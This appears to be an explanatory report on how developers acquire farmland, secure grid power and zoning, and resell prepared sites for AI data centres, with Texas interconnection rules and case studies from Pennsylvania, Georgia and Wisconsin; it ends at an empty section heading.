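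The developer has at most $4.5 million at risk until closing, when it pays another $38.5 million for the land. If it had instead bought the land at the start for $43 million and the project had failed after three years, it would own farmland worth $6 million, a loss of $37 million. On these terms, a developer needs about one in nine projects to succeed to break even with options, compared with one in two if it buys outright.

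The landowner receives an average of $500 an acre a year for the option, about three times the average cropland rent, and can also farm the land. But a developer that expects to succeed one time in five could pay $6 million for the option instead of $1.5 million and still make a small profit on average, so the landowner has more room to bargain than a comparison with farm rent suggests.

If the land doubles in value, whether the landowner has lost $40 million depends on the cause. If the developer raised the value by winning a power commitment, much of the gain would not exist without the developer's work. If the value rose because technology companies started bidding for land throughout the county, the landowner could have had that gain by waiting. Giving the landowner a share of the resale gain covers both cases, and nobody has to prove why the value rose.

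### Why the last parcel can cost the most

Few farms are large enough for a whole campus, so the developer usually needs several neighbours to sell. Suppose several families own the 1,000 acres in the example. The developer has options to buy 950 acres for a total of $38 million, but the last 50 acres hold the only route to the transmission line. The complete site would be worth $80 million to the developer, and the 950 acres alone would be useless. The developer could therefore pay up to $42 million for the last 50 acres, or $840,000 an acre, rather than give up the site. Money already spent on studies doesn't change that limit, because the developer can't recover it either way.

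The last owner would have even more power if the developer had already bought the other farms. Abandoning the project would leave the developer with 950 acres worth only $5.7 million, so it could justify paying up to $74 million for the last 50. Developers therefore try to get every parcel under option before buying any, then close on all of them at once. As a result, a family's sale can be cancelled because a neighbour refuses to sell.

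In practice, the last owner rarely has that much power, because the developer can often change the boundary. If the developer could buy another 50 acres for $2 million and reroute the line for $3 million, it would have no reason to pay the last owner more than $5 million, or $100,000 an acre. In Mason County, Kentucky, the company approached dozens of landowners, according to Fortune (2026). Ida Huddleston and several neighbours refused to sell, and the company then revised its plans around the willing owners. Moneywise reported that it was seeking to rezone about 2,080 acres in 28 parcels.

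Foley warns that a survey can reveal strips of land between farms that look adjacent on a map. A developer that misses such a strip may be unable to build as planned, or may have a defect in its title, the legal proof of ownership that a lender will examine.

A developer can also weaken the last owner's position by promising to pay every family the highest price that any of them receives. In the example, an extra $10,000 an acre would cost $0.5 million for the last 50 acres alone, but $10 million if everyone had to receive it, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to refuse. The promise also protects families who sign early from finding out that a neighbour got twice as much.

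### The arguments over secrecy

Many developers rely on secrecy instead. They use confidentiality agreements, newly formed companies whose names don't identify the developer, and short deadlines that leave families little time to compare offers. In Mason County, Andy Grosser, whose father turned down $10 million, said the buyer's representatives wanted answers within about five days. By late March 2026, the representatives had contracts ready on 28 properties, and confidentiality agreements still kept the company's name from the public, according to The Bullvine.

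Five days is very little time for a decision of this size. McEowen points out that many ways of reducing tax on the sale disappear once the owner signs a binding contract, so a family needs legal and tax advice before signing. A confidentiality agreement should at least let the owner consult a lawyer, an accountant and any lender with a claim on the farm.

Secrecy is hard to keep in a small community. According to WPR's *Mysterious land offers in rural Brown County raise concerns*, a local estate agent in Greenleaf, Wisconsin, made offers for land on behalf of a Delaware company called Bear Creek DevCo. The agent told Kyle Swalheim, a landowner, that other owners had already agreed to sell, but could not tell him what the buyer planned to build. Swalheim called his neighbours, who concluded that the project was probably a data centre. Little more than a week after the offers began, about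 a dozen residents went to a planning meeting to object. WPR traced the company's address to Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a Houston developer that had worked on the early stages of the Port Washington site.

The argument for secrecy is that if owners learn a technology company needs their land, each has a reason to sell last and ask for more. A rival developer could also take an option on one essential field and demand a large payment for it. If enough people do this, the project moves elsewhere and even the families who wanted to sell get nothing. Land prices in Boone County appear to have risen after Indiana announced the LEAP district, which gives this argument some support.

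But landowners could have received the higher price that developers want to avoid. Swalheim was offered $50,000 an acre, while another Greenleaf resident was offered $120,000. Differences in houses or location may explain part of that gap, but owners who cannot compare offers cannot tell. Public records can reveal prices later. Wisconsin Watch (2026) used them to show that one Port Washington family had sold 173 acres for $59,000 an acre, but by then the family could no longer use the information.

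Neighbours who are not selling complain instead that they hear about the project too late to influence it. *This Land Is Their Land* (Nargi, 2026) describes a proposed data centre in Henry County, Indiana, on 585 acres sold by heirs who do not farm. Kiley Blalock, whose family farms next to the site, is fighting the project and does not know what the heirs received. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city and state approved incentives for a company called Degas before Meta revealed that it was behind the project.

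The developers' argument for secrecy is reasonable while they are still collecting options, but it does not justify hiding prices after they have bought the land. By then no landowner can delay the project by holding out, and secrecy mainly helps the same company pay less for its next site. A confidentiality agreement that expires at closing would meet the developer's main need. It would not help residents who want to object before the county rezones the land, so they depend on local officials to require earlier disclosure.

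### How 96 owners in Salem Township sold together

In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 owners of about 1,700 acres near a nuclear plant formed a group and then looked for a buyer. Jack Sordoni, founder of a firm called 4-3 Consulting, organised them, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*. *The Americans Striking It Rich in the Data-Center Buildout* (Parker, 2026) describes land developers visiting Marilee and David Kiliti at their farm about two years earlier. The owners stayed together while 4-3 marketed the land, negotiated with buyers and worked through zoning and approval of a master plan. JLL handled the sale with a local broker, and one seller said the owners paid nothing out of pocket.

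QTS, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, bought the land in March 2026 for $586 million, an average of about $345,000 an acre. Early reports gave lower prices, including about $540 million in Columbia Scanner's *Massive data center buyouts leave some homeowners worried about the future* (2026). Two years before the sale, the land was worth less than $5,000 an acre, according to Science Blog's *Ninety-six landowners in Salem Township, Pennsylvania sold about 1,700 acres* (2026).

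Individual owners received between about $1 million and more than $35 million. At the average price, those sums would buy about three acres and just over 100 acres, so the range is consistent with a similar price per acre for everyone, though prices may have varied because some properties included houses. At the average price, Michael Hodgson's 14 acres would have brought about $4.8 million and Doyle Watts's 23 acres about $7.9 million. Watts, who retired early after the sale, said, "We stuck together, and I think we got a better price."

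Watts may be right, but the location would have attracted high offers anyway. High-voltage lines already cross the land, and the Susquehanna plant beside it can produce about 2,500 megawatts. Amazon had paid the plant's owner $650 million for a neighbouring data centre campus in March 2024. Few other groups of farmers have comparable land to sell, so Salem's price is a poor guide to what others could expect.

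Still holding the land when the township approved the plan probably helped the Salem owners as much as their numbers did. A farmer who signs an option usually agrees on a price before anyone has secured zoning, so the site developer keeps most of the gain if the county approves. The Salem owners could share in that gain, but they also took more of the risk. If no buyer had appeared, they would have waited two years without receiving any option payments, unless the group had negotiated some along the way.

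Selling as a group weakens a single owner's power to hold out, though Science Blog goes too far in arguing that it removes that power. An owner can still refuse to join or threaten to leave just before closing. But in a group, that owner would be risking the neighbours' money as well as the developer's profit, which is harder to do in a township of about 4,000 people. The buyer gets the whole site in one negotiation but can no longer play one seller off against another.

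A project with many sellers also has many supporters when local officials vote on it. Salem Township was due to receive $9 million from the deal for emergency services, roads and other needs, which gave residents who weren't selling a reason to support it too. But some people living near the site had received no offer and worried about what would happen to their homes.

Landowners on Pageland Lane in Prince William County, Virginia, joined together to sell more than 2,000 acres to the developers QTS and Compass. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William County residents look to sell land outside Gainesville* describes neighbours on Sanders Lane later trying to do the same, working toward options with a potential buyer. A group can therefore use the same contract as a single farmer while negotiating its terms together.

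Salem's organisers are now trying to repeat the sale on a larger scale. Their new group includes 194 families according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026), and more than 200 landowners with over 4,000 acres according to Connect CRE's *Proposed Energy, Digital Infrastructure Project in Pennsylvania Advances*. On October 27, 2026, at a meeting dominated by supporters, the township supervisors voted to nearly triple the area where they allow data centres. The group has offered $43 million in community benefits, including $12 million for a small hospital, and wants $1.4 billion for the land. That is up to about $350,000 an acre, close to what QTS paid. At the end of October, the group was still looking for a developer.

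## Securing electricity and permits

To turn farmland into powered land, developers usually seek the utility's commitment to supply electricity and the local government's approval at the same time, because each can take years. A developer may therefore have to put down a large deposit for electricity before it knows whether the county will let it build.

### From application to energisation

A site developer starts by asking the local utility for a large-load connection. Texas, for example, passed a law on such connections, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It covers customers that want 75 megawatts or more, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The application gives the location, the maximum demand and a schedule for reaching it. The developer must also show that it controls the site. Schaper Energy Consulting, which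 works for developers, asked the state to accept an exclusive purchase option as proof, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

Engineers then study whether the new demand would overload existing lines and what the utility would have to build. Texas used to study projects one at a time. In June 2026 its Public Utility Commission approved a plan for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to study them in groups. ERCOT was due to tell developers in August whether they were in the first group, called Batch Zero, and to publish a transmission plan in autumn 2027, according to Utility Dive. The study was going to take more than a year even before later delays. Developers still wanted to be in Batch Zero because ERCOT will allocate the grid's current capacity to it. Later groups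 may have to wait years for new lines (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*).

After the study, the developer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement that sets the amount of power, the schedule and who pays for what. The utility orders transformers and builds a substation and any lines the site needs. This may take two or three years if the site is beside a line with spare capacity, but major new transmission works take five to 15 years, according to CBRE IM. The last step is energisation, when the utility switches on the supply. A large campus then increases its demand over several years as new halls open.

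Many developers expect to move faster than this. In October 2025, most large projects in Texas aimed to start up by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. (The update gives the year as 2026, but its figures fit only 2025.) A transmission plan published in autumn 2027 would leave about nine months to build whatever it required, so only sites that need little new equipment are likely to meet that date.

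A House committee version of Texas Senate Bill 6 requires a utility to preserve a customer's ability to connect and contracted capacity once it has approved the customer's request and received a payment that meets the state's standards, unless the payment is later refunded. A utility has no duty to supply a site just because it has accepted an application or written an encouraging letter.

Even a binding commitment may not guarantee power at all hours. ERCOT's new process lets some customers connect if they agree to reduce their use when local lines are overloaded. A site developer might accept this to get power sooner, but a tenant that needs its chips to run continuously may want backup generation or a lower rent. Lenders therefore need to know how many megawatts the utility has promised and when it can interrupt the supply.

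### The Texas charge of $50,000 a megawatt

A draft Texas rule from March 2026 contained two separate charges of $50,000 a megawatt. Reports that the state charges data centres this amount refer to that draft.

The first was financial security, a deposit or guarantee that a developer had to provide before the study. A developer that abandoned or shrank its project would forfeit about 80% of this security, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The second was a non-refundable fee, due within 30 days of the study's conclusion. Any security left over would count toward this fee, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Neither charge covered a substation, and the customer would also have paid the full direct cost of its connection.

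On September 18, 2026, the commission adopted a softer rule that dropped the non-refundable fee (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The table compares the two versions, using details from *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026).

| Term | March draft | Rule adopted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Initial study fee | Varied with the size of the request | $100,000 for every request |
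| Non-refundable connection fee | $50,000 a megawatt | None |
| Security when a customer leaves capacity unused | Customer gets back 20% | Utility deducts unpaid bills and returns the rest |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |

The draft rule required security of $50,000 a megawatt, but Novaknown does not give the amount in the adopted rule, which may differ.

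The draft rule would have required a campus seeking 1,000 megawatts from the grid to post $50 million of security before the study. A developer that then gave up would have lost $40 million, about nine times the $4.5 million at risk in the three-year land option described earlier. Under the adopted rule, the initial study costs the same campus $100,000, or $100 a megawatt.

### Paying for the grid

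A new campus needs some equipment that serves only its own site, such as a substation and a short power line. In Texas, the customer pays for this through a contribution in aid of construction, which covers the utility's building costs. The campus may also require upgrades to shared lines elsewhere on the grid. Utilities generally recover the cost of these upgrades through all customers' rates, so customers argue over how to divide it.

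Texas has divided much of its transmission cost among users according to how much power each draws when the grid peaks in each of four summer months. A data centre that predicts those four peaks and briefly cuts its demand can avoid a large part of the charge. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) proposed using the peaks of all 12 months instead, which would make the charge harder to avoid.

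Another risk is that a campus reserves far more power than it uses. The utility has built for the full amount, but ordinary bills depend largely on actual demand. Some utilities now set a minimum monthly charge in a large-load tariff, which is a set of prices and conditions for their biggest customers.

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved one of the best-known data-centre tariffs, for AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes Columbus. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85% of the power they have reserved, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which they build up their demand. They must also prove that they can afford these payments, and pay an exit fee if they cancel the project.

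Suppose a campus reserves 1,000 megawatts at an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt a month but uses only 300. It would pay $36 million a year without a minimum charge and $102 million under Ohio's 85% rule. Without the rule, the utility would have to recover the $66 million difference from other customers or lose it.

The exit fee stops a customer from escaping the minimum charge by closing its account. However, the customer may be a project company whose only asset is an unfinished data centre, so utilities ask for a deposit, or for a guarantee from a company with more money.

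### How speculation fills the queue

Developers can request a grid connection at little cost to speculate on the value of a site. A developer that wants to build one campus can apply in several places and keep whichever site gets power first. Several developers may also be competing for the same tenant. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November 2026 that queues were "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT", and blamed speculation by developers (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

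These requests delay serious projects because engineers cannot tell which ones will be built. If they assume every project will go ahead, they plan lines that may not be needed. When a large project drops out, the study results for nearby projects can change, and the engineers may have to repeat the studies. Texas officials described the old project-by-project reviews as "lengthy and repetitive".

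The latest statewide total for Texas is an estimated 474 gigawatts of interconnection requests, reported in August 2026 (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the record demand on ERCOT's grid, 91.1 gigawatts. Published totals differ widely, partly because the queue has grown quickly and partly because the figures count different things. For example, *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives figures for a single utility, Oncor in Dallas.

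| Date | Gigawatts | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Just under 72 | Large requests under study in ERCOT | Henry |
| October 2025 | Over 200 | The same | Henry |
| June 2026 | More than 438 | Large requests ERCOT was tracking | Utility Dive |
| August 2026 | 474 | The whole ERCOT queue, about 90% of it data centres | Walton, Novaknown |
| August 2026 | About 200 | The 250 to 300 projects that ERCOT planned to audit | Novaknown |
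| September 2026 | 312 | Requests to Oncor alone | Nexithon Technologies |
| Autumn 2026 | 45 | Oncor projects submitted to the state's new process | Nexithon Technologies |

Oncor's figures are the most useful for judging how much of the queue is serious. The utility submitted only about a seventh of its requests to the new process, but even those total 45 gigawatts, more than its record demand of 33.3. ERCOT conditionally accepted 24 gigawatts as base load, including 10 already receiving power, and classed the other 21 as load to study. The requests Oncor did not submit are not necessarily speculative, since some of those projects may apply later.

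Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections on August 3, 2026, and ordered an audit of the queue. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). These disclosures make it harder for a developer to hide behind a newly formed company while collecting options. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

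The audit also delays serious projects. The research firm BNEF estimated that it could hold up 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them as much as $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The upper figure is about $300 million a gigawatt, roughly what four months of delay would cost the owner of the finished but idle campus described earlier.

Rules are changing in other states too. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees transmission between states, found that most grid operators had inadequate rules for large loads and told those operators to write new ones. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reports that David LaCerte of the commission said it would dictate solutions if the operators failed. The rules may therefore change between a developer's application and its signed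 agreement.

### Deposits and credit tests

A deposit discourages speculation if the developer loses it by walking away. Suppose a company requests 1,000 megawatts at each of ten sites but intends to build only one campus. If each study costs $100,000, the ten requests cost $1 million. Under the Texas draft, withdrawing nine of them after posting security would have cost $360 million. A company that requested power at one site and meant to build there would have faced a $50 million fee, about 0.1% of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

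A refundable deposit screens out fewer projects because a developer that withdraws loses only the use of the money. In the Texas debate, Schaper suggested interim security of $3,000 a megawatt. NRG (2025), a power company, suggested a refundable deposit of $10,000 a megawatt, with customers also paying the full cost of their connections. At an interest rate of 8%, NRG's deposit would cost a 1,000-megawatt project $0.8 million a year. Both proposals came from businesses that benefit when more large customers connect.

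Ohio offers some evidence that stricter terms work. AEP Ohio counted about 30 gigawatts of data-centre requests before its tariff took effect and about 13 gigawatts afterwards. The drop shows that many developers would not accept the terms, though some may have had good projects but too little money.

The main objection to these tests is that they favour the largest companies. The Texas draft accepted cash, a letter of credit from a highly rated bank, or a guarantee from a parent company rated at least BBB− or Baa3, the lowest investment-grade ratings. A hyperscaler could guarantee $50 million at almost no cost. A small developer without a rated parent would have to put up cash or pay a bank for a letter of credit. If its investors expect a 12% return, tying up $50 million in cash costs $6 million a year. Larger deposits also reduce the profit from reselling a prepared site. Some small developers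 would give up, leaving landowners with fewer bidders.

Utilities can reply that they need to know whether a customer could still pay if its project failed, and that a credit rating measures this. The danger for ratepayers is that a utility builds lines for a campus that never opens and adds the cost to their bills. The Energy Mag describes limiting this risk as a growing focus of policy in Texas. Ratepayers gain nothing from competition among developers if they have to pay when the weakest ones fail.

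Utilities' interests sometimes differ from those of their customers. The Texas draft would have subtracted fees and forfeited deposits from a utility's rate base, the investment on which it earns a regulated return. This would have helped customers but reduced the utility's profits, and Mondaq lists it among utilities' concerns.

Security requirements are costly for small developers, but that is a better reason to change when they pay than to let them pay less. A utility has little money at risk during a study and much more once it orders transformers. If the required security started small and rose with the utility's spending, a small developer could test a site but would have to find a tenant or a stronger partner before construction. The utility would still need to charge a substantial study fee to deter companies from applying for power at many sites.

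### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, they promised to build, bring or buy new power generation to meet their needs and to pay for the grid upgrades required to connect their data centres.

The pledge is voluntary, though some investors describe it as a federal mandate. The official text is Proclamation 11014, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). It has two operative clauses, reproduced in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026). One declares that the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States", and the other records that seven companies have accepted them. Neither clause orders a company to pay or sets a penalty for breaking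 the promise. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, also treats the pledge as self-commitment by the industry rather than a new legal requirement.

The pledge may still influence what companies offer. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a two-gigawatt data centre in Pecos, Texas, and said it would fund all of the energy infrastructure. But most site developers and landlords, who often apply for the grid connections, did not sign the pledge. An interconnection agreement or a tariff protects lenders and ratepayers better because the utility can enforce it.

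### Zoning as a financial risk

Most farmland is zoned for agriculture, so a developer usually has to ask the county or town to rezone it. Elected officials can often refuse even if the application meets every technical standard. If they approve it, opponents may challenge the decision in court or, in some places, force a public vote. Lenders usually want the appeal period to end before they advance money, because a court could cancel the approval after construction has begun.

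A developer loses more from a refusal if it has already committed money to electricity. Under the Texas draft rule, a developer that lost a zoning vote could have forfeited $40 million on a 1,000-megawatt project. The adopted rule lets the developer recover any money it does not owe, so losing a vote also costs less. Elsewhere, a developer can reduce the potential loss by asking the utility to delay the largest payments until after the vote.

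Some projects also need annexation, which moves land from a county or township into a neighbouring city. The city may be able to supply water and sewers, and may be more willing to approve the project. But annexation adds another vote and possibly another lawsuit, because the township would lose control of the land and perhaps the taxes from it. If the purchase option expires during the dispute, the developer has to buy the land without approval, pay for an extension or give up the site.

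A development agreement is a contract between the developer and the local government. The developer might promise to build roads, extend water pipes, limit noise or pay a fixed sum. In many states, the local government can promise in return not to apply later zoning changes to the project for a set number of years. That promise is valuable to a lender because building a campus can take longer than a council's term, and a new council might change the zoning.

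The agreement can also create new debts. A developer that must finish a $30 million road by a certain date may owe the full cost even if it has built only the first of several planned halls. A later buyer of the site may inherit this duty, so buyers and lenders check who has guaranteed it and whether missing the deadline would cancel the zoning or any tax concessions.

### Moratoria and New York's pause

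A moratorium temporarily stops a government from accepting or approving applications, often while it writes new rules. The local restrictions described earlier range from short pauses to outright bans. Even a short pause can end a project if the developer's option expires or a tenant chooses another site. In the earlier example of a three-year option, another year at the final year's rates would cost $1.7 million in option payments, studies and legal work, if the landowner agreed to extend. A developer can ask for a clause that automatically extends the option during a moratorium, but the landowner should ask to be paid for the extra time.

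New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centres on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. It requires the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications to build or expand data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The order exempts some facilities, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education.

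The pause has no fixed deadline and lasts until the state completes a study of data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* describes the pause as lasting one year. Hochul expects the study to take about that long, which would end the pause around July 2027, but a developer should allow for a longer wait.

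The state legislature had passed a separate one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Opposition to rapid building therefore seems to extend well beyond the governor's office, so developers cannot count on a change of governor to remove the risk.

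New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests in its grid queue in May 2026, according to Linklaters, and more than eight gigawatts of that had arrived in 2025. The order does not cancel those requests, but a developer with an incomplete permit application may have to keep paying for land and electricity studies without knowing when it can build. A developer that already has its permits can offer tenants a site that few competitors in the state can match until the pause ends.

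## Reselling prepared sites for profit

Site developers often profit by selling the land they have prepared to a data-centre developer or a hyperscaler. People in the trade call the smaller and more speculative resellers "wildcatters", after the prospectors who drilled for oil on unproven land.

### Four ways to resell a site

A site developer needs the least money to resell a site if it assigns its purchase option to a buyer instead of buying the land itself. In the earlier example, the developer has a three-year option on 1,000 acres and would still owe the landowner $38.5 million to complete the purchase. If the site is now worth $80 million, a buyer could pay the developer up to $41.5 million for the option and then pay the landowner the $38.5 million.

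Other resellers buy the land and then sell it, so they normally need the full purchase price first. *The Rack Report* (Boyce, Madigan and colleagues, 2026) describes intermediaries who avoid this through a back-to-back closing, in which they exercise the option and sell to the final buyer in quick succession, so that the buyer's money can pay the landowner. But the intermediary needs a committed buyer before the option expires.

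A reseller can also sell the company that holds the site. The buyer takes over the options, permits and utility agreements together, which is simpler than transferring each one and asking for consent. The buyer also takes over the company's debts and any promises to the county, so if it finds problems, it will usually want a lower price or a guarantee.

The last method is for the reseller to take less cash and keep a share of the data centre, which could earn it far more than a quick sale. It also takes on construction risks, and lenders get paid first. Courtney Hammond, a property lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, told Pascus that some energy companies instead buy whole parcels, resell part of the land and stay on as the power supplier.

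### Who resells sites, and with whose money

Local entrepreneurs often start with little more than a few options to buy land and good contacts. In Coweta County, Georgia, a local firm called Atlas Development worked on Project Sail, a proposed data centre, alongside Prologis, a much larger property company. DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* describes residents struggling to work out what each company was doing to get the project approved.

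Larger site developers can afford to buy land outright. Bisnow's *'The Great Gold Rush'* reports that Tract paid $136 million in 2024 for 2,100 acres in Buckeye, Arizona, or about $65,000 an acre. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, led by the former Microsoft executive Brian Janous, has raised and spent $300 million across all its sites on land, agreements with utilities and electrical equipment. Its best-known sale, of the Port Washington site to Vantage, brought in $200 million before costs.

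Some of the luckiest sellers were investors who secured power early in the decade for sites in Texas where they expected to run Bitcoin mines. David Claros of the property broker Newmark told Bisnow in early 2025 that power-ready land there sold for about $800,000 an acre, compared with $2,500 to $10,000 for land nobody had studied. Owners can also lease out such sites instead of reselling them, as CleanSpark decided to do.

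Banks have little to lend against at this stage, since an option may expire worthless. The money therefore comes mainly from investors who accept a high chance of loss in return for a share of the profit. In August 2025 the private equity firm Silver Lake and Commonwealth Asset Management launched a $400 million business to assemble powered land in the United States, Canada and Britain. Walter-Warner reports in *Developers muscle into game as "powered land" becomes next frontier* that they call such land the "key scarce input" for AI data centres. The property company Hines has entered the same business and gives utilities financial guarantees that a small reseller could not match.

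### How many sites have to succeed

Suppose a reseller spends *C* on every site it tries, and a successful site yields a margin *M* before that cost. If a share *p* of its sites succeed, its average profit per site is *pM − C*. It breaks even when

*p = C ÷ M*

With an illustrative cost of $3 million and a margin of $200 million, the break-even success rate is 1.5%. Morris Betesh, founder of the finance broker Arrow Real Estate Advisors, describes a similar margin on land that costs $50 million and sells for $300 million. The $3 million cost is also plausible. Bisnow reports that a first power study costs $50,000 to $100,000 and a more detailed one usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which leaves most of the $3 million for option payments, lawyers and permits.

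A reseller that breaks even on average still takes a large risk. With ten sites and a 1.5% chance of selling each, it would have an 86% chance of selling none. To be safe, it would need hundreds of sites, or enough skill to choose much better ones.

Betesh says resellers think like venture capitalists, "I'll place 10 bets, and if two hit, then I'm a rich man." At the costs above, two successes would be enough, since ten sites would cost $30 million and two successes would bring in $400 million. But if the reseller also loses a $50 million deposit on every site, *C* rises to $53 million and the break-even rate to 26.5%, so two successes in ten are no longer enough. If the utility returns the deposit on successful sites, the break-even rate is 21.2%, still slightly above 20%.

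| Terms, with two successes in ten | Total cost | Margin from two sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $30 million | $400 million | $370 million profit |
| $50 million lost on every site | $530 million | $400 million | $130 million loss |
| $50 million lost only on failed sites | $430 million | $400 million | $30 million loss |
| Deposits on only the four most promising sites, lost on the two that fail | $130 million | $400 million | $270 million profit |

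The last row shows how much the timing of the deposit matters. A reseller that can finish its cheap studies before it pays the deposit will abandon most bad sites at a cost of $3 million each. If the utility requires the deposit first, the reseller has to pay $53 million to learn that a site is bad.

Carrington Brown of the investment firm Affinius Capital told Pascus that six years ago a developer could secure land and get a utility's letter of intent for a few hundred thousand dollars. A formal commitment now takes hundreds of millions. Much of that money may pay for equipment or be returned later, but if a reseller lost $200 million on each failed site, it would need more than half its sites to succeed.

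Sites can also fail together. When Texas paused new connections in August 2026, a reseller with ten sites there faced delays on all ten, however carefully it had spread them across the state.

### Lamar County, Georgia

In July 2025 Amazon paid about $270 million for 985 acres beside a motorway in Lamar County, between Atlanta and Macon. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that the property had last sold in 2023 for less than $3.5 million. If both sales covered the same land, its price rose at least 77-fold in two years.

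High Falls 75, a company belonging to the warehouse developer Doug Adams, sold the Georgia property to Amazon's data center division for $270 million. The clerk of the county's superior court confirmed the sale, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Amazon's data center division pays $270M to buy sprawling Georgia property* (2025). henryga.news' *19 MSF of Industrial Space Approved at I-75 and High Falls Road* cites an earlier purchase by High Falls 75 of 1,143 acres for $7.8 million, reported in May 2023, but only 679 of those acres were in Lamar County. The company then assembled another 468 acres in Lamar. At least 306 of Amazon's 985 acres must therefore have come from the later purchases, so the $7.8 million and the $270 million almost certainly do not cover the same land.

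The 2023 purchase cost an average of about $6,800 an acre. At that price, all 985 acres would have cost $6.7 million, and Amazon paid about 40 times that. If the later 306 acres cost $20,000 an acre because their owners had heard about the project, the total would be about $10.8 million, and Amazon paid about 25 times that. The gain was very large under either estimate, though neither includes what Adams spent on planning.

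Adams was planning warehouses at the time. In August 2024 the company filed plans for Legacy 75, an industrial park with 19 million square feet of buildings, which it expected to complete in ten years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described it as a sequel to Adams's River Park, a nearby warehouse development that had sold 12 of its 16 sites. The original plan for Legacy 75 also included 900 homes and possibly a quarry, but Adams gave up both during the rezoning negotiations.

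The county approved industrial zoning for 1,112 acres on October 24, 2024, eight weeks after the company filed its plans. County staff said that much of the land already had industrial or commercial zoning, so the vote mainly put the whole property under one set of rules, including buffers beside homes, a church and streams. The plan set aside 981 acres for industrial buildings. Amazon probably bought most of that land, because its purchase was almost the same size, at 985 acres.

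So between the sales, Adams combined separate properties, agreed the zoning and planned the site. It is unclear whether Adams also secured electricity. Neither Amazon nor the county's chairman mentioned it in their statements about the sale, and Adams's broker cited a non-disclosure agreement. Amazon said it was still "performing due diligence" on possible data-centre locations, and it had not yet brought its plans to the county.

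Amazon has paid less than a third of the Lamar price per acre elsewhere in Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the company bought 430 acres in Covington, east of Atlanta, for $36 million, or about $84,000 an acre. The timing of the purchases and the electricity available at each site could explain the difference, but Amazon was clearly willing to pay a lot for a large industrial site that was already zoned.

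### Greenleaf, Wisconsin

Cloverleaf's proposal for a data centre in Greenleaf ended within weeks of the company's first offers to landowners. Cloverleaf wanted about 500 acres, according to Baxtel's directory page *Cloverleaf*. On January 12, 2026, residents met to discuss how to stop the project, and Cloverleaf's executives spoke with village officials the same evening. The company then withdrew, and its chief development officer, Aaron Bilyeu, blamed a lack of support from local leaders, according to NBC 26's *Cloverleaf backs out of AI data center proposal in Greenleaf*.

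Cloverleaf probably lost little money by withdrawing early. If it had bought 500 acres before asking the village, it would have paid $25 million even at its lowest reported offer of $50,000 an acre, for land worth about $4 million as ordinary Wisconsin cropland.

Any owners who wanted to sell missed out on far more than they could have earned from farming. An owner of 100 acres would have received $5 million at that price but still has land worth less than $1 million. Their neighbours kept the village they wanted, and Cloverleaf paid neither group for the outcome.

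Cloverleaf had also given up on a site in Carlton, a town in neighbouring Kewaunee County. Some people there wanted the investment because the local economy had stagnated since a nuclear plant closed, but the town's chairman said residents did not want the data centre. After both failures, Bilyeu told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that the company was still looking for a site in the state.

In November 2026 the neocloud Lambda said it would use a one-gigawatt campus that Cloverleaf had prepared in Lowndes County, Alabama. Counting Port Washington, Cloverleaf now has two known successes and two known failures. Its true success rate is probably lower than one in two, because a reseller can drop a site before anyone outside the company hears of it. Cloverleaf is also seeking approval for 633 acres in Oklahoma.

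### Do resellers earn their profits?

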